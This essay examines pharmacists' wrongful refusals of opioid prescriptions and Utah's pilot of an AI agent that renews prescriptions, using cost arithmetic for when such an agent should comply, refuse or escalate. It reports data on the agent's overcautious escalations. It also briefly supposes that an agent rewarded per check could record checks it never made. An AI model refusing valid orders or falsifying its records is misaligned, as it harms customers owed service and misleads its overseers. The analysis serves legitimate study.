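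Omnicare had transferred $660 million to other CVS companies in 2023. Becker's *CVS, Omnicare reach $440M Justice Department settlement* (2026) describes a second agreement, in which Omnicare's creditors gave up possible claims against CVS over that money. As this case shows, a large judgment may be worth little if the subsidiary that owes it cannot pay. A deployer could create the same problem by running a risky AI agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

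The CVS case also began with a pharmacist. Hillary Estright, a former CVS pharmacy manager in Tennessee, filed it under the same whistleblower law, according to Insurance Journal's *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit* (2024). Both pharmacists saw the work firsthand, and the law offered them a share of the money if their claims succeeded. An AI agent has no use for a reward and usually no way to contact a prosecutor. If a company replaces the people at the counter with AI agents, fewer employees will see what is going wrong, and regulators may have to inspect the agents' records to detect violations.

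### Warnings an AI agent cannot see

Suppose a bank's fraud team discovers on Monday that an account belongs to a swindler. On Wednesday, a customer who thinks the account belongs to a builder asks the bank's AI agent to send $9,000 to it. The agent cannot access the fraud team's findings, so it makes the payment. On Connolly's reasoning, the bank knew about the swindler when it made the payment, even though the agent lacked that information.

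Under this approach, a court could ask what the fraud team knew, which would avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what an AI agent believes. But it comes from one trial judge's ruling on a drug regulation, and it may fail if no person knew. If an automated monitor flagged the account and nobody read the alert, the bank could argue that none of its employees knew. A deployer might then prefer to leave its alerts unread, which is another reason to use an objective test.

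The AI agent would not need the whole fraud file, which may contain confidential information or mistakes. The payment system would only need to make the agent stop and refer the payment to the fraud team.

The deployer should also keep a record of refusals that every copy of the agent can check. The patient in Colorado got the tablets at another Walmart three days later, but someone refused by one copy of an AI agent can open a new conversation and try again within seconds. The deployer should be more careful about blocking a person or business altogether, because a mistaken block would also stop all their legitimate orders. A named employee should decide on any block and be able to reverse it.

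Rewards are harder to get right. A developer or deployer that trains an AI agent to complete as many tasks as possible, and counts a refusal or an escalation as a failure, gives the agent much the same incentive as CVS's bonuses gave pharmacists. Leaving risky orders out of the score would not fix this if the agent still had to clear its whole queue by a deadline. The score should count stopping a bad order as a success and stopping a good one as a failure, which requires test orders already known to be good or bad.

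The deployer also needs to confirm that the checks took place. CVS pharmacists sometimes recorded calls they had not made, and an AI agent rewarded for each recorded check could learn to do the same. Comparing the agent's records with the phone system's log would reveal any calls that were never made.

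## Patients refused valid prescriptions

Edith Fuog's doctors prescribed opioids for the chronic pain she has had since she developed breast cancer in 2011 and then a serious infection. She says nearly 30 CVS pharmacies in Florida refused to fill her prescriptions. She offered the pharmacists her medical records and pleaded with them to call her doctor on his personal phone. One pharmacy manager allegedly replied that the DEA was looking too closely and that filling the prescription was "too much of a liability and a risk". Fuog sued CVS, and *Notice of Additional Authority* (Hamburger and Spoonemore, 2022) reproduces a ruling that sets out her allegations.

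The Justice Department later accused the same chain of knowingly filling invalid opioid prescriptions during some of the same years. Both accusations could be true. If pharmacists have no time to check which prescriptions are valid, one branch may fill a corrupt doctor's prescriptions while another turns away a cancer survivor.

### How often pharmacists refuse

Nobody has a reliable national figure on patients refused valid prescriptions. The trustees of the American Medical Association (AMA) looked for one and called the data "sparse" in *Reference Committee B*, a set of papers for the AMA's June 2026 meeting. State databases of controlled drugs list only what pharmacies dispense, so they don't record refusals. Patients' electronic health records probably don't either.

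In a 2022 study by the American Society of Addiction Medicine, 45% of respondents said a pharmacy had declined to fill a prescription for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Most of the patients got the drug from another pharmacy, but 14% could not get it at all. The trustees do not say who the respondents were, how the society chose them, or whether the 14% is a share of all patients or only of those refused. The 45% also does not measure how often pharmacies refuse, because someone refused once in several years counts the same as someone refused every month. Patients who go without buprenorphine may return to illegally made fentanyl, but what happened to the patients in this study is unknown.

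There is less evidence on pain patients. The trustees cite a small Texas study in which cancer patients described difficulty filling opioid prescriptions, partly because of bad experiences with pharmacists. They also note that Walmart has acknowledged complaints about refusals in 40 states. This shows that the problem is widespread but not how common it is, because Walmart runs more than 5,000 pharmacies and the trustees do not say how many complaints there were.

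The trustees also don't measure how much harm a refusal at the counter does. They say it could leave patients in pain or lead them to buy toxic street drugs, which is plausible. The closest research they cite is a 2022 study of opioid prescribers in West Virginia by Sedney and colleagues. Fear of investigation there left fewer doctors willing to prescribe opioids, and some patients whose doctors stopped treating them turned to illicit drugs. But those patients had lost their doctor, whereas someone refused at a pharmacy still has a prescription to take elsewhere, so a pharmacy refusal may do less harm.

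Pharmacists also make the opposite mistake and fill prescriptions they should refuse. In another study the trustees describe, 75% of the pharmacists who responded said they had filled prescriptions they thought were unsafe because they felt the prescriber knew the patient's history or situation better. The researchers also gave them five hypothetical cases and concluded that pharmacists were more willing to advise patients and consult prescribers than to withhold a dangerous drug after the prescriber had confirmed the prescription.

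### A cream for rosacea

Some refusals are mistakes. An eye doctor in central New Jersey prescribed a cream for rosacea, a skin condition that can contribute to inflamed eyelids, and a pharmacist refused to fill the prescription because it was "outside the prescriber's specialty". Donald Cinotti, another New Jersey eye doctor, told the American Medical Association about the case. The reason was not a mix-up between the doctor's degree, a DO, and an optometrist's OD, as Cinotti had wondered. Optometrists may not order such drugs. Cinotti and his colleagues then found similar refusals of other eye doctors' and anaesthetists' prescriptions for sedatives, anti-anxiety drugs and skin treatments.

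The pharmacist in this case needed to know only that a fully licensed doctor may treat conditions outside their specialty, not the patient's medical history. The pharmacist could also have called the eye doctor to ask why they had prescribed a skin cream.

The AMA wants laws that would require a pharmacy to fill a valid prescription or immediately send the patient to another pharmacy and notify the doctor. This would work well when the first pharmacy has run out of the drug or a pharmacist has a moral objection to it, but not when the dispute is about whether the prescription is valid. For example, the Walmart pharmacist in Colorado Springs would hardly have helped the patient by sending them to the branch in Falcon.

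The AMA also opposes company-wide blocks on doctors without due process. That is reasonable, because a mistaken block affects all the doctor's patients. But CVS kept filling Howard Diamond's prescriptions for weeks after his indictment, so a fair procedure would also have to be quick. A chain could suspend a doctor's opioid prescriptions at once and hear the doctor's side within days.

### The pharmacists' reply

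Pharmacists answer that they carry the legal risk of filling an invalid prescription but lack the records that would show whether it is valid. The doctor has examined the patient, while the pharmacist may have only the prescription and a list of earlier purchases. The AMA's trustees accept much of this. They agree that a pharmacist may lawfully refuse a prescription after concluding that it has no legitimate medical purpose, and that phoning a corrupt doctor is unlikely to settle the matter.

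Pharmacists' lack of records is a bigger problem when doctors resent their questions. In 2023 the AMA adopted a policy condemning "inappropriate inquiries" from pharmacies about the medical reasons for a prescription. Pharmacists have to guess which questions are appropriate, even though under the federal rule they must consider the medical reason for an opioid prescription.

The reply is much weaker when a pharmacist refuses to look at records the patient offers, as Fuog alleges. But patients have also objected to requests for records. Susan Smith, who sued Walgreens and Costco, complained that they demanded comprehensive medical records before dispensing opioids. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), she said she had taken the same dose of morphine, prescribed by the same doctor, since 2012. A pharmacy could reasonably ask for her diagnosis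 and treatment plan once, keep the answer on file, and ask again only if something changed, because asking at every refill would add very little protection.

### Illinois and Minnesota

The Illinois law leaves decisions about chronic pain to prescribers but does not remove the pharmacist's duty. It took effect on 7 February 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes*. It covers chronic pain, which the Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 570/315.7* defines as pain that lasts more than 12 weeks and harms a person's functioning or well-being.

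Doctors compare opioid doses by converting each to an equivalent amount of morphine. Under the more useful part of the Illinois law, guidelines based on these amounts must not predetermine what anyone prescribes, dispenses or pays for, unless federal law requires it. State senator Laura Fine, who sponsored the law, said that the treating physician should manage chronic pain, without limits that ignore how much treatment a patient needs (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Fine measure to expand chronic pain treatment signed into law* (2025)).

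Minnesota's law, which the AMA dates to 2024, is more direct. It bars pharmacists, health plans and the companies that manage drug benefits from refusing an opioid prescription "solely" because the dose exceeds a preset threshold. A pharmacist can still refuse a high dose if, for example, the customer also pays cash and lives far from the doctor. Allowing this is sensible, but a pharmacist who wants to refuse can usually find a second reason.

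Both laws therefore target the fixed limit but still let a pharmacist refuse a prescription they honestly doubt. The federal penalties for filling an invalid prescription remain the same.

### What happened to the patients' lawsuits

Fuog and Smith both blamed a 2016 opioid guideline from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, or to justify the decision carefully. It also said that acute pain would rarely require more than seven days of opioids. Fuog said this advice covered only patients starting opioids and excluded cancer treatment and palliative care. She alleged that CVS had turned the two figures into hard limits at its pharmacies.

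Both women sued under federal laws against disability discrimination. Smith filed hers as a class action in August 2020. Costco denied having any policy that restricted opioid sales. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.*, Walgreens admitted to a policy for denying opioid prescriptions but said it treated every patient alike. Judge Charles Breyer allowed Smith to rewrite her complaint, then dismissed the case for good in September 2022. A month earlier, he had ruled against Walgreens in the San Francisco case.

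Those two rulings conflict less than they seem to. San Francisco proved that Walgreens had failed to check prescriptions. Smith had to show that Walgreens discriminated against disabled people, and a policy can be medically foolish without being discriminatory.

In *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Smith's suit. She had argued that a limit on large opioid prescriptions was in effect a limit on disabled people. The court said that none of the research she cited linked disability to prescriptions above the alleged limit, and that she had not shown how many disabled people could manage on smaller prescriptions. It added that anyone with a prescription above the limit, disabled or not, might have the same trouble filling it. The decision does not set a precedent.

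Fuog got further. In May 2022 a federal judge in Rhode Island let her claim against CVS's pharmacies continue, though he dismissed the claims against its drug-benefits business. He found it plausible that CVS had the policy she described, given the refusals at nearly 30 branches and the pharmacists' remarks about the guideline. He noted that Costco had refused Smith only three times and that she had regularly filled her prescriptions at Walgreens. He also accepted, for the time being, that having a large opioid prescription might stand in for disability, much as using a wheelchair does. At that stage he had to take Fuog's allegations as true, so he did not decide whether CVS had the policy.

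Discrimination law does not fit these complaints well. Smith's real grievance was that pharmacists had refused her medicine she needed, and it would have been the same if they had treated every other customer that way. Neither ruling decided whether a particular refusal was medically justified.

### A penalty on one side only

When a pharmacist wrongly fills a prescription, there is a record of the drug, dose, doctor and date that government lawyers can count years later, but a wrongful refusal may leave no record. The refused patient may also have no legal claim, as in Indiana, where a statute protects pharmacists who refuse in good faith. The Massachusetts ruling that Walgreens had to tell a doctor about a stalled prescription is an unusual example of a duty that helps patients get their medicine.

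An example with invented odds shows how strongly fines could push a pharmacy towards refusing prescriptions. Suppose it earns $10 on each prescription and faces a 1% chance of the $80,850 maximum federal fine for each improper one it fills. An improper fill then costs about $810 on average, while a refusal costs $10 in lost earnings. On money alone, the pharmacy should refuse any prescription with more than about a 1.2% chance of being improper. At that threshold, it would turn away about 80 patients with valid prescriptions for each improper prescription it stopped.

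If a wrongly refused patient had a 10% chance of recovering $500, the cut-off would rise to about 7%, or roughly 13 genuine patients for each bad order. But the pharmacy would then also fill more improper prescriptions. Unless the penalty also leads the pharmacy to check, it only trades one error for the other. A better rule might penalise a refusal only if the pharmacist made no reasonable effort to resolve the doubt, such as reading records the patient offered.

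Real pharmacies also have commercial reasons to fill prescriptions, including the volume bonuses and waiting-time targets at CVS and Walmart. These don't usefully offset the legal pressure to refuse, because neither gives a pharmacist a reason to check carefully with the doctor. A pharmacist who has 15 minutes and fears the DEA can save time by filling an ordinary-looking prescription and refusing an unusual one without reading either.

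### Did lawsuits cause the refusals?

The best evidence that concern about liability led to the refusals is what the CVS manager allegedly told Fuog, but that is one person's reported explanation, and it also mentioned the DEA and the CDC guideline. Fink, an emeritus professor of pharmacy law, describes a case matching Smith's in which the patient claimed that the chain had adopted its limits to protect itself from more opioid lawsuits. The courts dismissed the case without testing that claim.

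Official bodies put more of the blame on the guideline. In 2019 a federal task force on pain attributed new restrictions at pharmacies to "widespread misinterpretation" of it, and the CDC warned against treating its figures as hard limits. The AMA found that insurers and drug-benefit managers had adopted similar limits. Lawsuits could still have been a cause. The CDC wrote its advice for doctors, so a pharmacy chain needed some reason to apply it when filling prescriptions, and being able to cite a federal agency's number in court would be a good reason.

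Both women sued in 2020, so the Ohio verdict of 2021 and the later settlements cannot have caused the refusals they first complained about, although the threat of such cases may have. Smith also said that pharmacists had ridiculed and harassed her since 2012, four years before the guideline. That sounds more like stigma, though the DEA was already punishing pharmacies by then, including the Sanford branches.

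The AMA has heard that some pharmacies avoid ordering more buprenorphine because they fear triggering a suspicious-order report, according to Mega Doctor News' *AMA Adopts New Public Health Policies to Improve Health of the Nation*. These pharmacies might tell patients only that the drug is out of stock. In the buprenorphine study, reasons for refusal included medical doubts, company policy and a belief that the DEA caps how much a pharmacy may dispense.

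Legal pressure has probably contributed to refusals of opioids and buprenorphine, but nobody has measured how much. It does not readily explain the refusal of the rosacea cream, since nobody was suing pharmacies over it. It also does not explain refusals on moral grounds. In a 2010 survey, nearly 6% of community pharmacists said they would refuse to dispense at least one controversial drug, such as emergency contraception, and would also refuse to transfer the prescription.

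The national opioid settlements may have produced better data, because they require pharmacies to document prescriptions that their pharmacists reject over red flags. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to work with those pharmacies to obtain figures on refusals and the reasons for them, according to the preliminary record in the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). Records that begin with the settlements cannot show on their own whether the settlements caused refusals to rise. Researchers would also need earlier figures or a comparison with pharmacies that never settled. The stated reasons may be unreliable too, like the Sanford branch's claim that it had run out of oxycodone.

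### When many AI agents refuse the same order

A business that deploys an AI agent may face a similar imbalance. If the agent pays a swindler, the customer complains and the bank has a record of the payment. If the agent refuses to pay a legitimate builder, the customer may pay another way, and the business may never learn that the agent was wrong.

Unlike a pharmacy database, the agent's log can include every refusal. The deployer should have a person review a random sample of refused orders and count how many were legitimate. Relying on complaints would miss the customers who gave up. The agent should also promptly tell the customer that it has refused and who can review the decision, even if it withholds details that would help a fraudster.

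A fixed limit does much less harm if it prompts a question instead of an automatic refusal. The CDC called for a careful justification at 90 milligrams, but Fuog complains that CVS used the figure to refuse prescriptions without further discussion. An AI agent that reaches its spending limit should likewise ask a manager, as the agent did with the $45,000 purchase order.

Most of the patients who were refused buprenorphine found another pharmacy that would dispense it. Fuog did not find another CVS that would fill her prescriptions, possibly because all the branches followed the same policy. Similarly, if many businesses use the same AI model and it wrongly flags one kind of order as suspicious, a customer refused by one business may also be refused by its competitors. The developer should therefore test for wrongful refusals before release.

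## Utah's AI prescription renewals and when to escalate

Pharmacies rarely record how many valid prescriptions they refuse, but Utah has begun to collect similar figures for an AI agent. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask the agent, made by the company Doctronic, to renew their prescriptions. Doctors have checked the renewals it recommended and the requests it passed on to them. These checks give a rough count of the renewals it wrongly recommended and the valid requests it held up.

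The AI agent does part of the doctor's job by authorising the prescription. But like a pharmacist, it starts from someone else's request and has to decide whether to go along with it. A human pharmacist still dispenses the drug.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with another state agency to relax a rule temporarily for one company. For Doctronic, it relaxed the rule that only licensed professionals may authorise prescriptions. Both sides signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite its title. It lets the AI agent renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement listed 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. None is a controlled drug, so the agent never handles the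 opioids at issue in the federal cases.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph, checks that the name matches the patient's, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. Federal law likewise makes pharmacists responsible for checking both that a prescription is authentic and that it has a medical purpose.

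If the AI agent cannot confirm the patient's identity or read the prescription, it refuses the request and gives an email address for technical support. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or the patient's answers suggest a complication, it escalates the request to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Originally, phase one covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions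 before it can leave phase one, and the state must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy pills would reveal very little about how the agent handles blood thinners.

Even so, 250 reviews can easily miss a rare danger. If one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 61% chance that the 250 included no such error. Reviewing another 1,000 would cut the chance of finding none in the whole set to about 8%, but the patients in the additional 1,000 would already have their drugs by then.

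The pharmacist is a further check, because AI renewals are labelled as such and the pharmacist can escalate any of them to a Doctronic doctor. That is better than asking a corrupt doctor to confirm his own prescription, as Hayes did, but the Doctronic doctor still works for the company whose AI agent approved the renewal. The pharmacist can also ask Doctronic for the details of the doctor who first prescribed the drug. That doctor is more independent and has probably examined the patient.

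### The medical board's call to stop

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. Without that decision, they argued, patients who keep refilling may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, later said officials had in effect told the board, "no, you don't have a say in it" (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

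The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. That deals with the immediate danger, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when the AI agent will act before any doctor reviews the renewal. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in a letter to the board's chair.

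The AI agent also lacks much of what a patient's regular doctor knows. The prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a worrying kidney test, a new diagnosis, or a note from last week telling the patient to stop taking the drug. In a policy memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats, but replied that ordinary practice often has the same gaps. Busy clinics approve refill requests in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone.

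The comparison is fair only up to a point, because an emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas a patient might use Doctronic routinely. The agreement does limit how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, but not require either, partly on the grounds that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners on the list, so the exclusion was evidently incomplete. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

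The programme still grew. On 5 October 2026, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state had new pilots, including ones for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Four days later, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI agent may diagnose mild cases and recommend a new treatment. At first, two doctors must approve each of its prescriptions. To reach the next stage, the agent must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. Doctronic's agreement also used how often its AI agreed with doctors as a benchmark, but set no pass mark. The agreement's 12-month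 term ended in October, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every company in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers the risks of its AI or pay claims from its own funds. The agreement also leaves patients free to sue. In its terms of service, however, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and the state now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

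Self-insurance is the weaker protection for an injured patient because the company can pay only from its remaining assets, as Omnicare's bankruptcy showed.

Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the office's FAQ describes as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor only served as the named prescriber, relied on the AI agent and never dealt with the patient. A patient could still sue that doctor, but the agreement mostly removes the threat to the doctor's licence, which gives a pharmacist a personal reason to hesitate. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the request, and it means the pressure to be careful has to fall on Doctronic.

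### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, all from the phase in which doctors reviewed every case. When the AI agent recommended a renewal and the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor also reviewed the case.

| Result | Share of its group | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| **AI agent recommended renewal** | | **72%** |
| First doctor agreed | 91% | 65.5% |
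| First doctor wanted more information | 9% | 6.5% |
| At least one of two doctors agreed | 97% | 69.8% |
| Neither doctor agreed | 3% | 2.2% |
| **AI agent escalated** | | **28%** |
| Doctor thought this appropriate | 69% | 19.3% |
| Doctor thought this overly cautious | 31% | 8.7% |

The AI agent escalated needlessly in nearly 9% of all cases and recommended a renewal that neither doctor would support in about 2%, so its overcautious errors outnumbered the others by roughly four to one. If only the first doctor's view counts, the two error rates are much closer, at 8.7% and 6.5%.

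The 97% figure is biased in the AI agent's favor. A second doctor reviewed a recommended renewal only when the first had disagreed, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Some second doctors would presumably have objected to renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, has a better comparison. It reports that doctors agreed with the AI agent as often as they agreed with each other.

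Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and cautions that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI agent had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the reviewer might not have known about them, and the doctor and the agent could have agreed on a mistake. The American College of Physicians also argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe.

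After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI agent and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). This is some direct evidence on harm, and it is reassuring about ordinary patients. But outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses that reviews of ordinary requests are unlikely to reveal.

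### When a check is worth its cost

The state welcomed needless escalations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state wrote in its data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." Whether that is right depends on how much burden a check adds and what it prevents, and simple arithmetic can show when an AI agent should escalate.

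Let p be the chance that an order is bad. Let H be the harm from acting on a bad order, L the loss from refusing a good one, and c the burden of having a person check. Suppose for now that the person always stops bad orders and approves good ones.

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Comply | p × H |
| Refuse | (1 − p) × L |
| Escalate | c |

Complying has a lower expected loss than escalating when p × H < c, or equivalently p < c/H. Refusing has a lower expected loss than escalating when (1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L. The AI agent should escalate when p is between those limits.

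Suppose H is 100, L is 10 and c is 1. The AI agent should then comply if p, the chance that the order is bad, is below 1%, refuse if p is above 90%, and escalate otherwise. If nobody were available to check, it should refuse once p passed L/(H + L), or about 9%. So an agent with nobody to ask should refuse an order with a 20% chance of being bad, although four out of five such orders are good. An agent that can ask should escalate, so that those four can still be carried out.

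The earlier example, in which a pharmacy weighed an average fine of $810 against $10 in lost earnings, did not include the option of checking the prescription. If a $5 phone call could always establish whether a prescription was proper, the pharmacy should call whenever the chance that it was improper lay between about 0.6% and 50%. It would then refuse far fewer genuine patients and fill fewer bad prescriptions.

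The Utah agent's caution looks justified on these invented values. It escalated 280 of 1,000 requests. With each check counted as a loss of 1 and each harmful renewal as a loss of 100, the checks are worthwhile if at least three of the 280 renewals would have caused harm. The doctors thought that 193 of them did need more information. That is far from showing that those renewals would have caused harm, but only a small fraction would have had to.

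The right limit varies by drug because H, the harm a wrong renewal could cause, varies too. Doctronic normally charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, which gives a rough price for a check. If wrongly renewing a blood thinner could cause a bleed costing $100,000, a check is worth paying for once the chance of that bleed reaches about 1 in 2,600. For an allergy pill that could do $500 of harm, the chance would have to reach about 1 in 13. The May memo used the same reasoning without the calculation, proposing that the AI agent ask anyone renewing one of three named blood thinners about unusual bruising, planned surgery and similar dangers, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question.

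The cost also has to fall on the right party. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit when the AI agent did not clear a request. The state says that its agreements are written so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". But a company that gives away a $39 visit after each escalation would seem to save money by escalating less, unless the visits bring in business. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations doctors thought unnecessary. That could be sensible, but suppose the right limit for complying without a check were a 1% chance that the order was bad. A company that paid for every check and expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would save money by raising that limit to 10%.

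### When the checker makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some bad orders. Suppose the person who reviews escalated orders approves 30% of the bad ones but never rejects a good one. The expected loss from escalating is then c plus the expected harm from the bad orders that get through, or 1 + 0.3 × p × 100. With the same values for H, L and c, the limits change as follows.

| Bad orders the checker misses | Comply if p is below | Refuse if p is above |
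|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| 89% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The lower limit hardly moves at first, because an order with a 1% or 2% chance of being bad is usually fine whoever checks it. The upper limit falls sharply because many highly suspicious orders are bad, and a weak checker approves a good number of them. For an order with a 50% chance of being bad, the expected loss is 1 with a perfect check and 5 with a refusal. With the weaker check it is 16, which is 1 for the check plus 15 for the 15% of such orders that are bad and get through, each doing a harm of 100. So an AI agent with a weak checker should refuse at a much lower chance of the order being bad than one with a good checker.

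With these numbers, a checker who misses more than 89% of bad orders is not worth asking. A corrupt doctor who confirms every prescription misses all the bad ones, so the pharmacist should decide as if there were nobody to ask. The same is true of an AI agent whose only contact is the manager it suspects. If the agent had an independent contact instead, it could escalate suspicious orders it would otherwise have to refuse, and so it would refuse fewer legitimate ones.

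If a checker catches every bad order but also wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the AI agent should comply when the chance that an order is bad is up to about 2.9%, instead of 1%, because escalating now risks refusing a legitimate customer.

These limits assume that reviewers check cases equally well however many arrive. An AI agent that escalates too much could overwhelm good reviewers, as the volume of alerts at CVS overwhelmed its pharmacists, and make them worse at catching bad orders. A deployer should therefore measure how many bad orders its reviewers catch on a busy day.

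### Whether the AI agent knows how unsure it is

The rule works only if the AI agent can estimate p reasonably well. An agent is calibrated if its stated chances match what happens, so that about 5% of the orders it rates as 5% likely to be bad turn out to be bad. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that language models tend to be overconfident.

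Underestimating an order's risk does more harm here than overestimating it. Suppose carrying out a bad order causes a loss of 100, and escalating to a perfect check causes a loss of 1. If an AI agent rates an order as 0.5% likely to be bad when the true chance is 5%, it complies, for an average loss of 5 instead of 1. If it rates a 0.5% risk as 5%, it escalates, for a loss of 1 instead of an average of 0.5. The first mistake adds 4 to the loss and the second adds only 0.5, which supports the state's preference for an overcautious system.

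A deployer can test an AI agent's calibration by grouping past orders according to the risk the agent estimated and counting how many in each group were bad. But telling a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk takes well over a thousand cases with known outcomes, and a doctor's disagreement is only a proxy for an outcome. Fixed triggers avoid part of this problem, because an agent that must escalate whenever a patient on blood thinners reports unusual bruising does not have to estimate the risk. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that narrow limits of this kind might keep patients safe, but argue that an agent with the power to prescribe still needs some measure of its own uncertainty in each case. That seems right for dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the triggers.

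The reason an AI agent is unsure also matters. Strong evidence may show that several drugs would suit the patient equally well (aleatoric uncertainty), or the agent may have data on few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). LaRocco and colleagues would have the agent show the doctor the competing options in the first case, but only the patient's clinical data in the second. Doctors tend to defer to a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong. A recommendation based on few similar patients is more likely to be wrong, so showing it could raise the share of bad orders the checker misses.

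### What 136 prescribers thought

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them doctors and most of the rest nurse practitioners. They asked how much a calibrated escalation mechanism would affect the clinicians' willingness to let AI agents prescribe. Of those who answered, 67.4% chose the strongest option, saying they would not permit AI prescribing without one.

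Only 23.5% of respondents supported letting an AI agent renew even low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions if no clinician had to sign off, and support for new prescriptions was 5% or less. Those who wanted a clinician to sign off would not necessarily permit AI prescribing even then. None of the four options rejected it outright, so someone who opposed all AI prescribing might well have picked the strongest option too.

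The question is also a weaker test of calibration than of escalation. The survey defined the mechanism as one that halts and sends a case to a clinician when the AI agent's confidence falls below a threshold, without explaining that the agent's confidence had to match its actual accuracy. In a separate question, clinicians compared two AI agents with one that never escalated, on a scale where 3 meant about equally safe. They gave the agent labelled "calibrated" an average of 3.71 and the one labelled "uncalibrated" 2.06. On average, then, they rated uncalibrated escalation as less safe than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance, but the labels alone may have led them to that answer.

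Clinicians wanted to see different things depending on the reason for uncertainty. When several drugs were defensible, 71% preferred a summary of the options. That fell to 36.9% when the patient was unlike those in the training data, while 46.9% wanted only the clinical data. This last group was the largest but not a majority, so the case for hiding the AI agent's suggestions rests more on the research about deference than on this survey.

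The clinicians then rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each of five parties was for a new prescription that caused a serious reaction: the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient. In two scenarios, the AI agent acted without escalating or revealing its confidence, which was low in one and high in the other. In the other two, it revealed its confidence, again low or high, and escalated, and the clinician agreed with it and wrote down why.

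On average, the three organisations received more responsibility than the two individuals in all four scenarios, though the gap was least clear when the AI agent had escalated with low confidence. When the agent had not escalated, clinicians blamed the AI company 0.29 points more if it had been highly confident. They gave the clinician 0.16 points more responsibility if the agent had escalated and been unsure than if it had escalated and been confident. The second result fits the idea that a person who makes the final decision after a clear warning should accept more of the blame, as someone who overrides an AI agent's refusal might have to. That difference is small, though, and LaRocco and colleagues treat both comparisons as exploratory.

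The average for individuals is somewhat misleading because it combines the clinician with the patient, who scored lowest every time despite having consented to the AI agent's use. Patients' low scores would pull the average down even if clinicians had accepted a good deal of responsibility. The caption to the study's chart makes an exception for the cases the agent escalated, which suggests that clinicians did accept it.

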